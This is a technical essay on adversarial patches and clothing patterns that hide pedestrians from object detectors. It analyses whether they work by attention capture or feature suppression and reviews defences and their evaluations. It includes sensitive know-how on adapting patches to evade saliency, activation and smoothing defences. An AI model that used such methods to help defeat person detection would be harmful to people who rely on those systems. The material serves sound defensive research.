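The hypothesis needs another step, because evidence for a person ought to raise objectness as well. Objectness also reflects how well a box fits, which suggests one. If the network took the patch for the entire person, a box around the whole body would fit badly. Let the patch measure 60 × 60 pixels and the body's box 100 × 300. The overlap is then

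$$\text{IOU}=\frac{60\times 60}{100\times 300}=0.12$$

and a well-trained network should give the large box an objectness score of no more than about 0.12. That would hide the pedestrian.

But a small box around the patch would fit this second person very well, and the detector should report a tiny person on the pedestrian's chest. Thys and colleagues trained their patch to lower the highest objectness score among all boxes, so training would have pushed down the small box's score too. Anyone who defends the hypothesis has to explain how both boxes can score low while the evidence for a person stays strong.

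A simple test would be to put a small photograph of a person on someone's chest, measure the objectness of the large box, and repeat this with a photograph of a dog and a scrambled version of the person, both the same size as the original. If the hypothesis is right, the small person should lower the objectness most. Wu and colleagues came close to this test by accident when they used a Seurat painting of a crowd, which did little better than plain grey on YOLOv2. That result counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, in which any recognisable figure would work.

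The network may respond to person-like features in the trained patch that people cannot see. One could test this by putting the patch on a bare wall and reading the scores of the boxes around it. If the patch has such features, the class score for "person" should be high there, even if objectness is low. If the class score is high only when the patch is on a body, the Grad-CAM heat comes from how the patch and the body combine rather than from the patch alone.

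### Greying out the hot pixels

Whatever causes the heat, it can help a defender. Liang and colleagues greyed out the 15% of pixels with the highest Grad-CAM scores and ran the detector again. It now found 46 of 50 people whom the patch had hidden. (With only 50 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%.)

The recovery does not show how precisely the map located the patch, because a rough location could be enough to restore most detections. If the 15% refers to the whole image, the grey area in a 416 × 416 picture is about 26,000 pixels, equal to a square 161 pixels wide, which is much larger than a board on most pedestrians. The grey area also didn't need to cover the whole patch, since Cheng and colleagues undid most of the 2019 pattern's effect by masking 30% of it.

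A control that greys out the same number of pixels elsewhere on the body, or in random places, would settle this. If random greying also recovered many people, the original result would reflect the patch's fragility more than what Grad-CAM found.

The detector found the recovered people even though the grey must have covered part of the torso, so the head, arms and legs were enough for a detection. But the patch may have been suppressing the network's features for those parts, so the recovery does not show that they were intact while the patch was there. Comparing the features over the legs before and after the greying would show whether the patch suppressed them.

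Liang and colleagues then found that the attack did not need the signature. They adjusted patches to remove it while still hiding people. Of 50 adjusted patches, 28 (56%) got past the greying defence, whereas only 4 of the 50 people with the original patch had stayed hidden. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be chance.

The figure of 56% probably understates how far a patch's Grad-CAM heat can diverge from its ability to hide a person. The defence always greys out the hottest 15%, however hot it is. To avoid being greyed out, a patch on the chest, in the middle of the person, must be colder than large parts of the body and the surrounding scene. Even a patch with average heat could have a corner greyed out and stop working.

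These results also weaken "person in person". If 28 patches could hide people without being among the hottest places on the "person" map, then hiding does not require strong person evidence on the chest. The hypothesis might still be true of the original patch. It might even hold for the adjusted ones if they carry evidence that Grad-CAM misses, but then the heat map, which prompted the hypothesis, would no longer support it.

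All these counts come from the June 2021 version. Liang and colleagues published a journal version in 2025, with Jianan Feng as a fourth author, and its title still refers to detection "WITH or WITHOUT Signature".

### People who appear in the part and vanish in the whole

The "without" refers to a defence that doesn't use heat maps. Liang and colleagues observed that a detector can find an attacked person in part of an image but miss them in the whole. Their defence runs the detector on a small region, then enlarges it. The detector should still find an ordinary pedestrian in the larger region, usually with a higher score because more of the body is in view. For example, if a region with only the head and shoulders gives a score of 0.55, extending it to the waist might raise the score to 0.70 for an ordinary person but lower it to 0.19 for someone with a patch on the chest. If a detected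 person disappears as the region grows, the defence treats this as a sign of an attack.

This defence caught 95 of 100 attacks. Its only assumption about how a patch works is that some region of the picture contains enough of the person to be recognisable but too little of the patch for it to work. The defence should also catch a patch in the corner of the picture, because the detector would stop finding the person once the region reached the corner.

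This defence can raise false alarms because it treats a corrected mistake the same way as a successful attack. For example, the detector may mistake a coat on a hook for a person in a small crop, then correctly drop the detection when the image includes the rest of the hallway.

Since the defence works whatever the mechanism, its success is not evidence for a particular one. Recording when the score drops as each region grows could provide such evidence. With a patch on the chest, the score might fall as soon as the region contains enough of the pattern. Or it might stay high until the region also includes surroundings beyond the body, which would point towards the context account. Growing the region in different directions from the same starting point would distinguish these two cases.

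### When a patch can escape the heat map

The adjusted patches of Liang and colleagues seem to contradict an earlier result from *SentiNet*, a 2018 defence for image classifiers that also starts by looking for regions with high saliency. It then pastes each suspicious region onto many clean photographs and counts how often the classifier misclassifies them. A region that an attacker has optimised causes errors far more often than an ordinary salient region such as an animal's face. In a physical test, the defence reliably detected a printed patch.

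The evaluation of *SentiNet* included attackers who knew exactly how the defence worked. They could lower their patch's saliency, but once it was low enough to avoid detection, the patch was no longer universal, meaning that it failed on most photographs other than the ones it was made for. This suggests that a patch's saliency and effectiveness are linked.

Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Network Interpretation*, trained patches that make a classifier predict a wrong class while keeping the Grad-CAM heat at the patch low. Because the attacker changes only the pixels in the patch, the patch causes the wrong answer, and a faithful heat map must highlight it. A short version of the paper, *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, reports that Grad-CAM no longer highlighted the patch although the attack still worked, and that the effect carried over to other heat-map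 methods. One of these covers parts of the image in turn and measures how the score changes, and one might have expected it to be harder to fool.

How can both findings be true? Part of the answer lies in the arithmetic of Grad-CAM. Many classifiers end by averaging each feature map over its $Z$ positions and taking a weighted sum:

$$y^c=b_c+\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every value in channel $k$ is then $w_k^c/Z$, which is also the Grad-CAM weight. Adding up the map over all positions, before the ReLU, gives

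$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}=y^c-b_c$$

So the total heat for a class equals its raw score, apart from a constant. An attacker who wants the classifier to answer "aeroplane" and raises that score by 12 must add 12 units of heat to the "aeroplane" map. Nothing in the equation fixes where they go. On a 7 × 7 grid, a patch that covers 4 cells could add 3 units to each of them, which would be glaring. It could also use its influence on distant cells and add about 0.27 units to each of the other 45, and the overlay would show no hot spot at the patch. (The attacker can also lower the scores of the competing classes, which requires no heat for "aeroplane" at all.)

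Universality makes the second option harder. The patch almost completely controls the values in its own cells, so heat placed there will appear in any photograph. The values in distant cells depend on the photograph, so a patch that has to work in any photograph can't rely on them. This would explain why the attackers in the *SentiNet* evaluation lost universality as they lowered the saliency. An attacker targeting a single photograph would have more freedom to use distant cells.

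This explanation is incomplete. The supplement by Subramanya and colleagues also covers universal patches and compares their Grad-CAM maps with those of ordinary adversarial patches. In its four printed examples, with the targets "aeroplane", "bike", "bird" and "boat", both kinds of patch made the classifier predict the target. Four examples don't establish a success rate, but they suggest that a patch can be universal and still keep its heat low to some degree. A patch with saliency low enough to mislead a person looking at the overlay may still be salient enough for an automatic search to find. *SentiNet* also checks whether a patch causes errors when pasted onto new photographs, as any universal patch will, and this check does not depend on the heat map.

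Later work on classifiers supports a middle position. *IAP* (2025), which describes an attack with nearly invisible patches, notes that saliency-based defences have succeeded and that targeted attacks are harder when they must avoid saliency. Its own method places the patch using a map of the image regions that influence the classifier's decision. Some heat is normal in those regions, so it gives a defender less reason for suspicion.

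The equation implies no such trade-off for an attack on objectness. An attacker who targets a classifier has to raise the score that the Grad-CAM map explains. Thys and colleagues instead had to lower objectness, which YOLOv2 computes with a separate set of weights, so their patch could have succeeded with any amount of heat on the "person" map, including none. This reasoning suggests that the heat is a by-product of training and should be easier to remove from detector patches than from classifier patches.

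The result of Liang and colleagues supports this, since their adjusted patches hid people and more than half escaped the defence, but it does not prove that the adjustment left the attack at full strength. Objectness and class scores share their feature maps, and their gradients mostly agree on ordinary pixels, so some changes that lower the patch's Grad-CAM heat may also weaken the attack. To measure any weakening, one would compare how many people the original and adjusted patches hide without a defence, at the same size and on the same photographs.

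## Weaker or stronger features: what happens inside the network

Objectness maps and Grad-CAM do not show whether a hiding patch weakens the network's features for a person or outweighs them, but measuring the features directly could. Several groups have measured features, mostly in image classifiers and mostly to build defences, and they usually found abnormally strong activity at the patch. This seems to be evidence against weakening, but most of these groups did not check what happened to the features of the object behind the patch.

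### Raising one label and lowering another

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, studied attacks that change a whole photograph slightly, so their results concern classifiers and not patches. (Xu also led the T-shirt study.) Most of the attacks aimed to turn one label into another, such as "badger" into "computer". The researchers divided each attacked photograph into squares of 13 × 13 pixels, undid the attack in one square at a time and recorded how the raw scores changed. If the score for the true label rises by $d_0$, the attack in that square had been suppressing this label. If the score for the target label falls by $d_t$, it had been promoting the target. They compared the two with the ratio

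$$r=\log_2\frac{d_t}{d_0}$$

Suppose cleaning one square raises "badger" by 0.5 and lowers "computer" by 2. Then $r=\log_2(2/0.5)=2$. Xu and colleagues count values above 1 as mainly promotion, values below −1 as mainly suppression, and values in between as a balance of the two. Most squares in the badger photograph promoted "computer". When the attack made the network classify a bald eagle as a hen, the squares on the eagle both suppressed "bald eagle" and promoted "hen".

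In this test, "suppression" means a lower score for a label, which can happen without weaker features. Xu and colleagues examined a ResNet-152 classifier with network dissection, a method that matches channels to concepts. It compares the areas of a photograph where a channel is most active with people's pixel-by-pixel labels, such as sky or lamp. The channels whose active areas changed most under attack matched human concepts better than randomly chosen channels did, especially in deep layers.

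That measure of change is the same whether the response in a marked area grows or shrinks. The evidence for the direction of change comes from a few printed examples. When an attack turned "airliner" into "seashore", aeroplane channels in the last layer responded more weakly and beach channels more strongly. Such examples show that both effects can occur together, but not how often they do.

Xu and colleagues also switched off ten channels in the last convolutional layer, the most sensitive of those that respond to a recognisable concept. Against an attack with 10 optimisation steps, this raised accuracy from 41.7% to 60.1%, whereas switching off ten random channels left it at 40.5%. Against 100 steps, accuracy rose from 15.7% to 33.6%. This suggests that the attack promotes these channels, because switching off a channel the attack had already silenced should change little.

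A hiding attack has no target label to promote. It could instead promote signals that lower the objectness score, or it could work by suppression alone. We therefore can't infer the mix of promotion and suppression in a hiding patch from the mix that Xu and colleagues found in classifiers.

### Why a small patch needs a strong response in a classifier

At each position of a grid, the values of all the channels together form a feature vector. Its norm is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared values. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, measured how far a patch changes these vectors in classifiers. They divided the largest change on the grid by the average norm in the clean photograph:

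$$R=\frac{\max_{i,j}\lVert \hat f_{ij}-\tilde f_{ij}\rVert}{\operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\lVert \tilde f_{ij}\rVert}$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the vector without the patch and $\hat f$ the vector with it. In the classifier ResNet-50, the average ratio was 1.05 at the end of the first stage of residual blocks, then 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39 at the ends of the next three. (In the shallower layers, which are less smooth, Yu and colleagues used the average change at the centre of the patch instead of the largest change.)

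Since $R$ measures change, a patch that set features to zero would also raise it. But the values leaving a residual block in this network cannot fall below zero, so decreases alone can change a vector by at most its old norm, which happens when every value drops to zero. For a patch at a random position, this would usually give a ratio of about 1. The 1.05 in the first stage could come from losses or gains, but the 3.39 in the last must come mostly from added activity.

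Yu and colleagues explain the strong response by how these classifiers reach a decision. They average the feature vectors over the whole grid before scoring the classes. A unit's receptive field may be very wide, but most of the influence comes from near its centre, so a small patch mainly changes the vectors close to it. Those few vectors have to shift the average for the entire photograph. Under assumptions that favour the attacker, the attack can succeed only if

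$$\sum_{i,j}\lVert \hat f_{ij}-\tilde f_{ij}\rVert>\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sum_{i,j}\lVert \tilde f_{ij}\rVert$$

On a 7 × 7 grid, a patch that changed all 49 vectors equally would have to change each by 0.71 times the average norm. If it reached only 10 of them, it would have to change each by about 3.5 times the average norm. Yu and colleagues used the spread of influence they had measured in ResNet-50 to calculate a minimum ratio of 2.2, which 99.2% of the test images exceeded. *PatchGuard* (2020) uses a similar argument for classifiers with deliberately small receptive fields, where an attacker has to create a small region of abnormally high values.

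This reasoning does not apply to YOLOv2, which computes the objectness of a box from a single cell, not from an average over the whole image. A patch on the chest lies in or near that cell and may still produce a very strong response, but the argument does not show that it must.

### Limiting the response

If strong activity carries the attack, limiting it should restore the correct answer. Yu and colleagues tested this with a layer that shortens any feature vector whose norm exceeds $\alpha$ times the average norm on the grid:

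$$g_{ij}=\frac{f_{ij}}{\lVert f_{ij}\rVert}\,\min\big(\lVert f_{ij}\rVert,\ \alpha\,\overline{\lVert f\rVert}\big)$$

With an average norm of 10 and $\alpha=1.1$, the layer shortens a vector of length 34 at the patch to 11 and leaves a vector of length 9 unchanged. The shortened vector keeps its direction, so the proportions between its channels stay the same. The network has one of these layers after every block.

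The table shows the accuracy of three ImageNet classifiers with $\alpha=1.1$, under the attack of Brown and colleagues.

| Classifier | Clean, no limit | Clean, with limit | Attacked, no limit | Attacked, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.3% | 59.6% |
| Inception-V3 | 77.9% | 74.3% | 0.4% | 59.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.6% | 65.5% | 4.7% | 49.5% |

Yu and colleagues trained new patches against the altered networks, so the attacks took the limit into account. These patches still succeeded on some photographs, and accuracy stayed 14 to 16 points below the clean figure. Some of that gap may come from the patch covering part of the object. Patches made for a single photograph were somewhat more effective, lowering ResNet-50's accuracy to 50.6%, compared with 58.3% for a universal patch at a slightly stricter limit.

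That is good evidence that patches against these classifiers need strong activity to work well, but it doesn't show that the attack depends on strong activity alone. The limit applies to the whole grid, so it also shortens strong vectors on ordinary objects, and every position contributes more equally to the average. A small patch then loses influence whatever its vectors encode. One of the failures is consistent with this explanation. The patch still worked in a photograph of chocolate sauce, and Yu and colleagues say this is probably because the sauce has little texture and produces only short vectors.

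The same test could mislead on a detector. *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame* (2022) warns that defences for classifiers do not automatically protect person detectors, and the toy network from the discussion of Grad-CAM illustrates this for clipping. Its body and texture channels shared one cell, where the patch lowered the raw objectness value to −1.4. Halving the norm of that cell's vector halves both channels, which gives −0.7. Objectness rises only from 0.20 to 0.33, so the detector still misses the person. Clipping would fail here even though the patch works by attention capture. A fair test has to limit the response in an earlier layer, where the grid is fine enough for the patch and the visible parts of the body to occupy different cells.

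### Unusual activity in detectors

Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, did look at detectors: SSD and RetinaNet, which are single-stage, and Faster R-CNN. Their defence, Z-Mask, compares each value in a feature map with what is normal for that channel. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over clean images, the value $h$ gets the score

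$$z=\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a position where it reaches 4 gets a score of 4, because the value is four standard deviations above the mean. Z-Mask averages these scores over large windows and then smaller ones to remove isolated peaks and keep connected regions. It does this in several layers and combines the results into two heat maps, one for the shallow layers and one that includes deeper layers.

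Rossolini and colleagues found that shallow layers show quite precisely where a patch is, but ordinary objects can also cause strong activity in them. Over-activation from ordinary regions did not persist in the deeper layers, whereas over-activation at patches grew with depth. Z-Mask therefore uses the deep map to choose a region and the shallow map to draw its outline. If activity in the outlined region is high enough, Z-Mask blacks out the region before the network makes its prediction.

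Z-Mask's heat map averages absolute values across channels, so despite the term "over-activation", unusually low activation in a region can raise the heat map's values just as unusually high activation does. Rossolini and colleagues refer to large activations throughout, and this is probably what they mostly observed, but the heat map alone can't rule out suppression at the patch.

The evidence is also limited because the patches were designed for attacks other than hiding people. Those on COCO photographs were meant to make the detectors assign wrong classes, while those in APRICOT, a dataset of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches, were meant to make detectors report objects that weren't there. A patch that imitates an object should produce strong features, but we can infer little from this about a patch that hides a person.

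*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) filled this gap with a benchmark of 11 defences on 11 detectors. Its dataset contains 94 types of patches and 94,000 images. The table shows average precision for people, averaged over the hiding attacks. LGS (local gradient smoothing) is a defence that smooths image regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, without using the network's features.

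| Detector | No defence | Z-Mask | LGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 21.73% | 49.46% | 63.04% |
| YOLOv3 | 28.4% | 77.26% | 85.12% |
| YOLOv5 | 46.03% | 62.72% | 72.45% |
| YOLOv7 | 65.14% | 69.26% | 72.71% |
| SSD | 16.59% | 56.65% | 64.91% |
| RetinaNet | 25.84% | 51.00% | 75.78% |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.37% | 62.25% | 80.55% |
| All 11 detectors | 30.74% | 56.71% | 71.58% |

Z-Mask improved detection on every detector, so hiding patches must often cause unusual activity too. But Z-Mask removes the patch from the image, so the recovery is no better a test of how the patches work than greying out hot pixels.

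Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence provide better evidence. Zheng and colleagues report that they could bypass LGS fairly easily by making the patch smoother. With Z-Mask, suppressing the over-activation also weakened the attack. If strong activity were only a by-product, an optimiser should be able to remove it without weakening the attack much, as happened with Liang and colleagues' adjusted patches, which lost much of their Grad-CAM heat and still hid people.

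Rossolini and colleagues had studied this trade-off by training patches on a weighted sum of two losses, one for the attack and one for the size of the over-activation:

$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{activation}}+\beta\,L_{\text{attack}}$$

Lower values of $\beta$ gave patches with less over-activation and less effect. This is partly built into the formula, because lowering $\beta$ also reduces the weight given to the attack, which reaches zero at $\beta=0$. A cleaner experiment would cap the activity, look for the strongest patch under that cap, and repeat with progressively lower caps.

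Kim, Yu and Ro proposed another detector defence in 2022, based on what they call adversarial patch-feature energy. Zheng and colleagues group it with Z-Mask among the defences that rely on known properties of patches, but it is not one of the 11 they tested.

### Many thresholds on YOLOv2's first layer

Any defence that looks for strong activity has to decide how strong is suspicious, and an attacker can aim just below a fixed limit. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, avoid a single limit by using 20. Their method adds up all the channels of YOLOv2's first convolutional layer, which gives one grid of values $M$. For each threshold $\beta$, it then keeps only the positions where

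$$M_{ij}\ge \beta\,\max(M)$$

The thresholds run from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. If the strongest value is 10, the map at $\beta=0.5$ keeps every position with a value of at least 5. A clustering algorithm groups neighbouring positions in each map. SpaNN records how many positions remain, how many clusters they form, the average distance between positions within a cluster and how much this distance varies. A small network uses the resulting 80 numbers, four for each of the 20 thresholds, to predict whether the image contains a patch.

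SpaNN assumes that, as the threshold rises, strongly activated positions thin out differently in an ordinary photograph than in one with a patch, where many of them lie close together. An attacker would have to imitate the whole curve, not just one point on it. SpaNN only raises an alarm and does not remove the patch. Saliuitl, another method from 2025, also thresholds early YOLOv2 feature maps at many levels and uses the results to locate patches.

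Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained SpaNN on patches made with Thys and colleagues' 2019 method and tested it with a natural-looking patch it had not seen. On INRIA photographs, SpaNN classified 90.15% of images correctly when the patch had hidden someone or displaced a box, and 92.12% when the patch had failed. Both figures include clean images. With two patches per person, the figures were 95.08% and 95.81%.

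SpaNN thus detects failed patches as well as successful ones. The first-layer signal it uses indicates that a patch is present, but not that the patch works, so the cause of the missed detection probably lies deeper in the network. The clean images contained no pasted pictures, so SpaNN may be responding partly to any square with sharp borders. Testing it on images with ordinary pictures pasted onto people would show how much.

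SpaNN measures how the positions with strong activity are arranged, not how strong that activity is. Its thresholds are fractions of the strongest value in each image, so doubling every value would leave all 20 maps unchanged.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues then trained patches to evade SpaNN, using seven weights on evasion and five patches per weight. At the weights where patches began to evade SpaNN, their effect on YOLOv2 fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. This agrees with the benchmark's result for Z-Mask, but the experiment has the same weakness as Rossolini and colleagues' weighted sum, because more weight on evasion means less weight on the attack.

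### Fine detail as a signature

Many defences assume that patches contain an unusual amount of high-frequency content, meaning rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. If they all did, the strong activity might just be the network's response to fine detail. But Thys and colleagues trained their 2019 patch to be smooth, which makes the assumption doubtful. When Yu and colleagues tested LGS on ResNet-50 with patches optimised to survive the smoothing, accuracy was only 1.0%. So a patch can fool a classifier without the sharp detail that LGS removes.

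Fine detail is also part of the usual explanation for why natural-looking patches are hard to spot, which is that their high-frequency content resembles that of their surroundings. Zheng and colleagues compared frequency histograms of five kinds of patch and found little difference between the natural-looking ones and the others.

Zheng and colleagues then measured how similar the patches were as images, using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by their features in a trained network. The abstract patterns were close to one another, while the natural-looking patches were further away. They conclude that defences fail on natural-looking patches because these differ from the patches the defences were developed against.

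The table shows average precision for people before and after two of the defences. PAD looks for regions that do not fit their surroundings, and NAPGuard is a detector trained to find patches. The last column gives the overlap (IOU) between the area NAPGuard marked and the actual patch. The last two rows are for natural-looking patches.

| Patch | No defence | PAD | NAPGuard | NAPGuard's overlap |
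|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch | 33.89% | 68.36% | 74.36% | 65.18% |
| T-SEA | 36.57% | 73.55% | 79.21% | 77.18% |
| Whole-garment texture | 44.41% | 72.78% | 68.2% | 49.23% |
| Hu and colleagues (2021) | 73.48% | 83.15% | 81.26% | 10.59% |
| DM-NAP | 71.23% | 84.59% | 74.01% | 35.01% |

Zheng and colleagues point out that the defences improve detection only a little against natural-looking patches. These patches hide far fewer people even without a defence, so there was less room for improvement. With PAD, the detectors found people more reliably behind natural-looking patches than behind the 2019 patch.

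The overlap figures support their explanation better. NAPGuard marked the abstract patterns fairly well and Hu and colleagues' patches hardly at all. PAD, which doesn't learn what patches look like, located both kinds about equally well. Training on the benchmark's wider range of patches also helped. Average precision with NAPGuard rose from 71.37% to 85.71% against DM-NAP, and three retrained defences gained an average of 15.09 points over seven attacks, including two whose patches were not in the training set.

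So fine detail does not explain what the patches have in common. The benchmark does not show whether natural-looking and abstract patches produce the same kind of activity inside the detector, because the Fréchet distance uses features from a network other than the detector.

### How a strong response and weak features can go together

Strong activity at the patch does not rule out feature suppression. Consider a toy network with two layers. In the first, $E$ responds to the edges of a body and $T$ to a texture. The second layer combines them into a body feature $B$, from which the network computes the raw objectness value:

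$$B=\max(0,\ E-0.6\,T),\qquad t_o=B-1.2$$

For a pedestrian with an ordinary board, let $E=4$ and $T=1$. Then $B=3.4$ and $t_o=2.2$, so objectness is 0.90. An adversarial patch raises $T$ to 6 and leaves $E$ unchanged. This over-activation in the first layer suppresses $B$ in the second layer to 0.4, so $t_o=-0.8$ and objectness drops to 0.31.

But the two could also occur together without one causing the other. The patch might weaken the body feature in some other way, while the strong texture response has no effect on the score. Or the body feature might stay intact while the texture directly lowers the objectness score, as in the toy network for Grad-CAM.

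One could tell these cases apart by limiting only the unusually strong channels at the patch in an early layer, then measuring the person's features in a later layer. In the toy network, lowering $T$ from 6 to 2 brings $B$ back to 2.8 and objectness back to 0.83. The table shows the result expected in each case.

| Role of the strong response | Later body features under attack | After limiting the strong response |
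|---|---|---|
| It weakens the body features | Weak | Body features and objectness recover |
| It outweighs intact body features | Unchanged | Only objectness recovers |
| It is a side effect | Weak | Neither recovers |

Each measurement needs a fixed patch, trained on the unaltered detector, and the ordinary board as a control. Yu and colleagues trained new patches for their clipped networks, which is the right way to test a defence but does not show how the original patch worked.

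In an early layer, replacing all the activity at the patch with the activity from the ordinary board amounts to swapping the patch for the board. The person would then reappear under any account, so the result could not distinguish between the accounts. The limit therefore has to leave the rest of the patch's response in place.

Researchers would also have to choose which features count as the person's before the test, because otherwise almost any result could be interpreted as suppression. Network dissection could identify these features by using photographs with labelled heads, arms and legs to find the channels that respond to each. A second test could then use activation patching to copy only these channels' values from the run with the ordinary board into the later layer of the attacked run. If the detector found the person again while the network still responded strongly to the patch,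 the loss of body features would explain why the patch hides people. If the detector still missed the person, the patch would also have to be acting through other channels.

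## Two clothing patterns said to work in different ways

In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) write that two clothing patterns fool detectors in different ways. The pattern from an earlier paper, *AdvReal* (2025), is said to draw the detector's attention to itself, while their own is said to weaken the features that signal a person. (Yuanhao Huang, who led both projects, is not the Huang who led T-SEA.) Attention capture and feature suppression usually appear as rival explanations of the same patch. If this account is right, a detector can miss people for either reason, and measurements inside it should show which one applies to which pattern.

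### One target for both patterns

The AdvReal team trained its clothing texture on photographs of pedestrians and on computer-rendered people in wrinkled clothes. For AdvSerial, Huang and colleagues added raised cameras and short sequences of movement so that the detector would keep missing a person from frame to frame. During training, the program stitches their texture together from overlapping tiles.

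Neither description mentions features, and neither does the main loss, which has the same form in both papers:

$$L_{\text{det}}=\text{conf}(b^*),\qquad b^*=\arg\max_b\ \text{IOU}(b,\,b_{\text{person}})$$

The program finds the candidate box that best overlaps the person and lowers its confidence. AdvSerial adds a term that lowers the raw objectness score over a sequence of frames and penalises a detection more heavily if it interrupts a long run of misses. Huang and colleagues write that they "explicitly suppress person-specific semantic features", but both terms contain only the detector's output scores. Training could equally have led to suppression or capture, so evidence that the two patterns work differently has to come from measurements.

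The first evidence that AdvReal works by capture comes from its own paper, where Grad-CAM maps show heat spread over the pedestrian when the pattern isn't worn and concentrated on the pattern when it is. When YOLOv5's confidence threshold was lowered to 0.1, the detector also reported the patch itself, with low confidence, as a person. This result fits the "person in person" idea that Liang and colleagues proposed for the 2019 patch.

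The loss may be a simpler explanation for why such a box survives. A small box on the chest overlaps little with the full person, so it is never $b^*$ and training does nothing to lower its score. Some of the heat on AdvReal may come from this remaining detection. AdvSerial's objectness term might have removed such a detection if the term also covers boxes other than $b^*$, but the paper doesn't make clear whether it does. The two patterns could then produce different heat maps even if they hid the full-sized box in the same way.

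### Lower scores under either explanation

Huang and colleagues tested AdvSerial clothing on YOLOv5n, a small version of YOLOv5, with 525 images of people wearing the pattern and 525 without it. Mean confidence for "person" fell from 84.30% to 39.38%. Confidence was below the threshold of 0.5 in 392 of the 525 patterned images.

The study concludes that the pattern suppresses person features in the middle and upper layers. But any successful hiding patch lowers the person's score. In the same study, AdvReal clothing lowered the mean confidence for standing people to 0.27, compared with 0.92 in ordinary clothing.

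They base another argument on how closely a box must fit the person. An attack succeeds if the detector draws no box that overlaps the person enough. Requiring more overlap therefore adds successes in which the detector found the person but misplaced the box. The table shows success rates on YOLOv2 in simulation.

| Pattern | Overlap of at least 0.1 | At least 0.5 | At least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
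| White | 14.29% | 16.95% | 42.29% |
| 2019 patch | 52.38% | 52.57% | 58.10% |
| AdvReal | 53.90% | 54.10% | 59.24% |
| AdvSerial | 89.71% | 89.71% | 91.81% |

Huang and colleagues take the nearly constant rate for AdvSerial as a sign that it suppresses person features and does not disturb the position of the box, but the rate for AdvReal is nearly constant too. Of the people the detector still found at a required overlap of 0.5, it missed about a fifth of those wearing AdvSerial and about a ninth of those wearing AdvReal when the requirement rose to 0.7. So the figures show that both patterns mostly remove boxes, but not that they work differently.

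The two patterns also fail in similar situations. Huang and colleagues filmed people standing, turning, swinging their arms, walking, running and sneaking. YOLOv5n detected people in AdvSerial clothing in 8.73% of cases when they stood and 35.63% when they walked. For AdvReal, the rates were 14.36% and 57.35%. Detection rates for both patterns were lowest when people sneaked and highest when they walked.

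According to Huang and colleagues, moving limbs expose unaltered parts of the body, and evidence from these parts overrides the texture. This is odd for a pattern that is supposed to weaken person features across the whole body, because the features of a bare arm should then be weak too. The explanation is also incomplete, because runners swing their arms too, yet the detector found only 15.82% of them in AdvSerial clothing.

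### What displaced points can mean

Huang and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the features that YOLOv5n computes just before its final detection layer for all 1,050 images. This method reduces each image's features to a dot on a two-dimensional plot and is designed to keep similar images close together. The dots for patterned images partly overlapped those for clean images but were shifted relative to them. Huang and colleagues interpreted this as a consistent shift in how the network represents people.

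t-SNE starts by converting the distances between feature vectors $x_i$ into probabilities of being neighbours:

$$p_{j\mid i}=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}$$

It then arranges the dots so that their neighbour relations on the page match these probabilities as well as possible. The method chooses the width $\sigma_i$ for each image so that every image has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. If all feature vectors in all images doubled in length, every $\sigma_i$ would also double and the probabilities would not change, so the plot could stay the same. The size of a gap on the page therefore does not measure how far the features moved, and the direction of a shift on the page has no fixed meaning.

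More importantly, a shift in a channel's values does not show that its response has weakened. Suppose a channel for bodies has values near 10 in clean images. A pattern that lowers them to about 5 or raises them to about 15 would produce a separate group of dots. A shirt with a busy but harmless print might also produce one, since the network would respond to the print. The plot needs a third set of dots for people in such a shirt.

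Huang and colleagues enlarged six parts of the plot. The clean and patterned images almost coincided in two of them and were clearly apart in the other four. If the displacement explains why the detector misses people, the 133 images in which it still found someone should lie mostly where the groups coincide. The study reports confidence scores for the whole set but not for each region. A more direct check would be to pair clean and patterned photographs of the same person in the same pose, subtract their original feature vectors, and test whether the differences point in the same direction. This could show that the pattern changes the features consistently, but not that the detector responds less strongly to people.

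### Six diffuse heat maps

The two patterns differ most visibly in their Grad-CAM heatmaps. Huang and colleagues show six samples in each of three conditions. With ordinary clothing, the heat follows the head, torso and limbs. With AdvReal, it peaks on the pattern, although some remains on the body. With AdvSerial, it spreads across the image without following the body's shape. They take the peaks as evidence for attention capture and the diffuse maps as evidence for suppression.

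Six samples are a small share of the study's 525 patterned images. The paper gives no rule for choosing them and no count of how often each type of map occurred, so the contrast may be typical or may hold only for clear examples.

Even if it is typical, a diffuse map is ambiguous, because it can appear without any change in the background. Suppose that in a clean image the heat is 8 on the body and 0.4 on the background. After the usual rescaling, the background is at 5% of the maximum and looks cold. If an attack lowers the body's heat to 0.5 and leaves the background at 0.4, the background is now at 80% of the maximum, so the map looks diffuse.

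Weaker body features could cause that drop. Intact features could also produce it if the pattern adds enough evidence against a person to cancel them out, because Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero. The diffuse maps are therefore consistent with suppression, but they don't rule out capture.

The comparison also mixes the type of pattern with the strength of the attack. AdvReal only partly lowered the confidence in these samples, so there was still a person score for Grad-CAM to explain. A fairer comparison would use images in which both patterns had lowered the score of the same full-sized box to a similar value, such as 0.1. If the AdvReal maps also became diffuse, the original difference between the maps would reflect how well each attack had worked.

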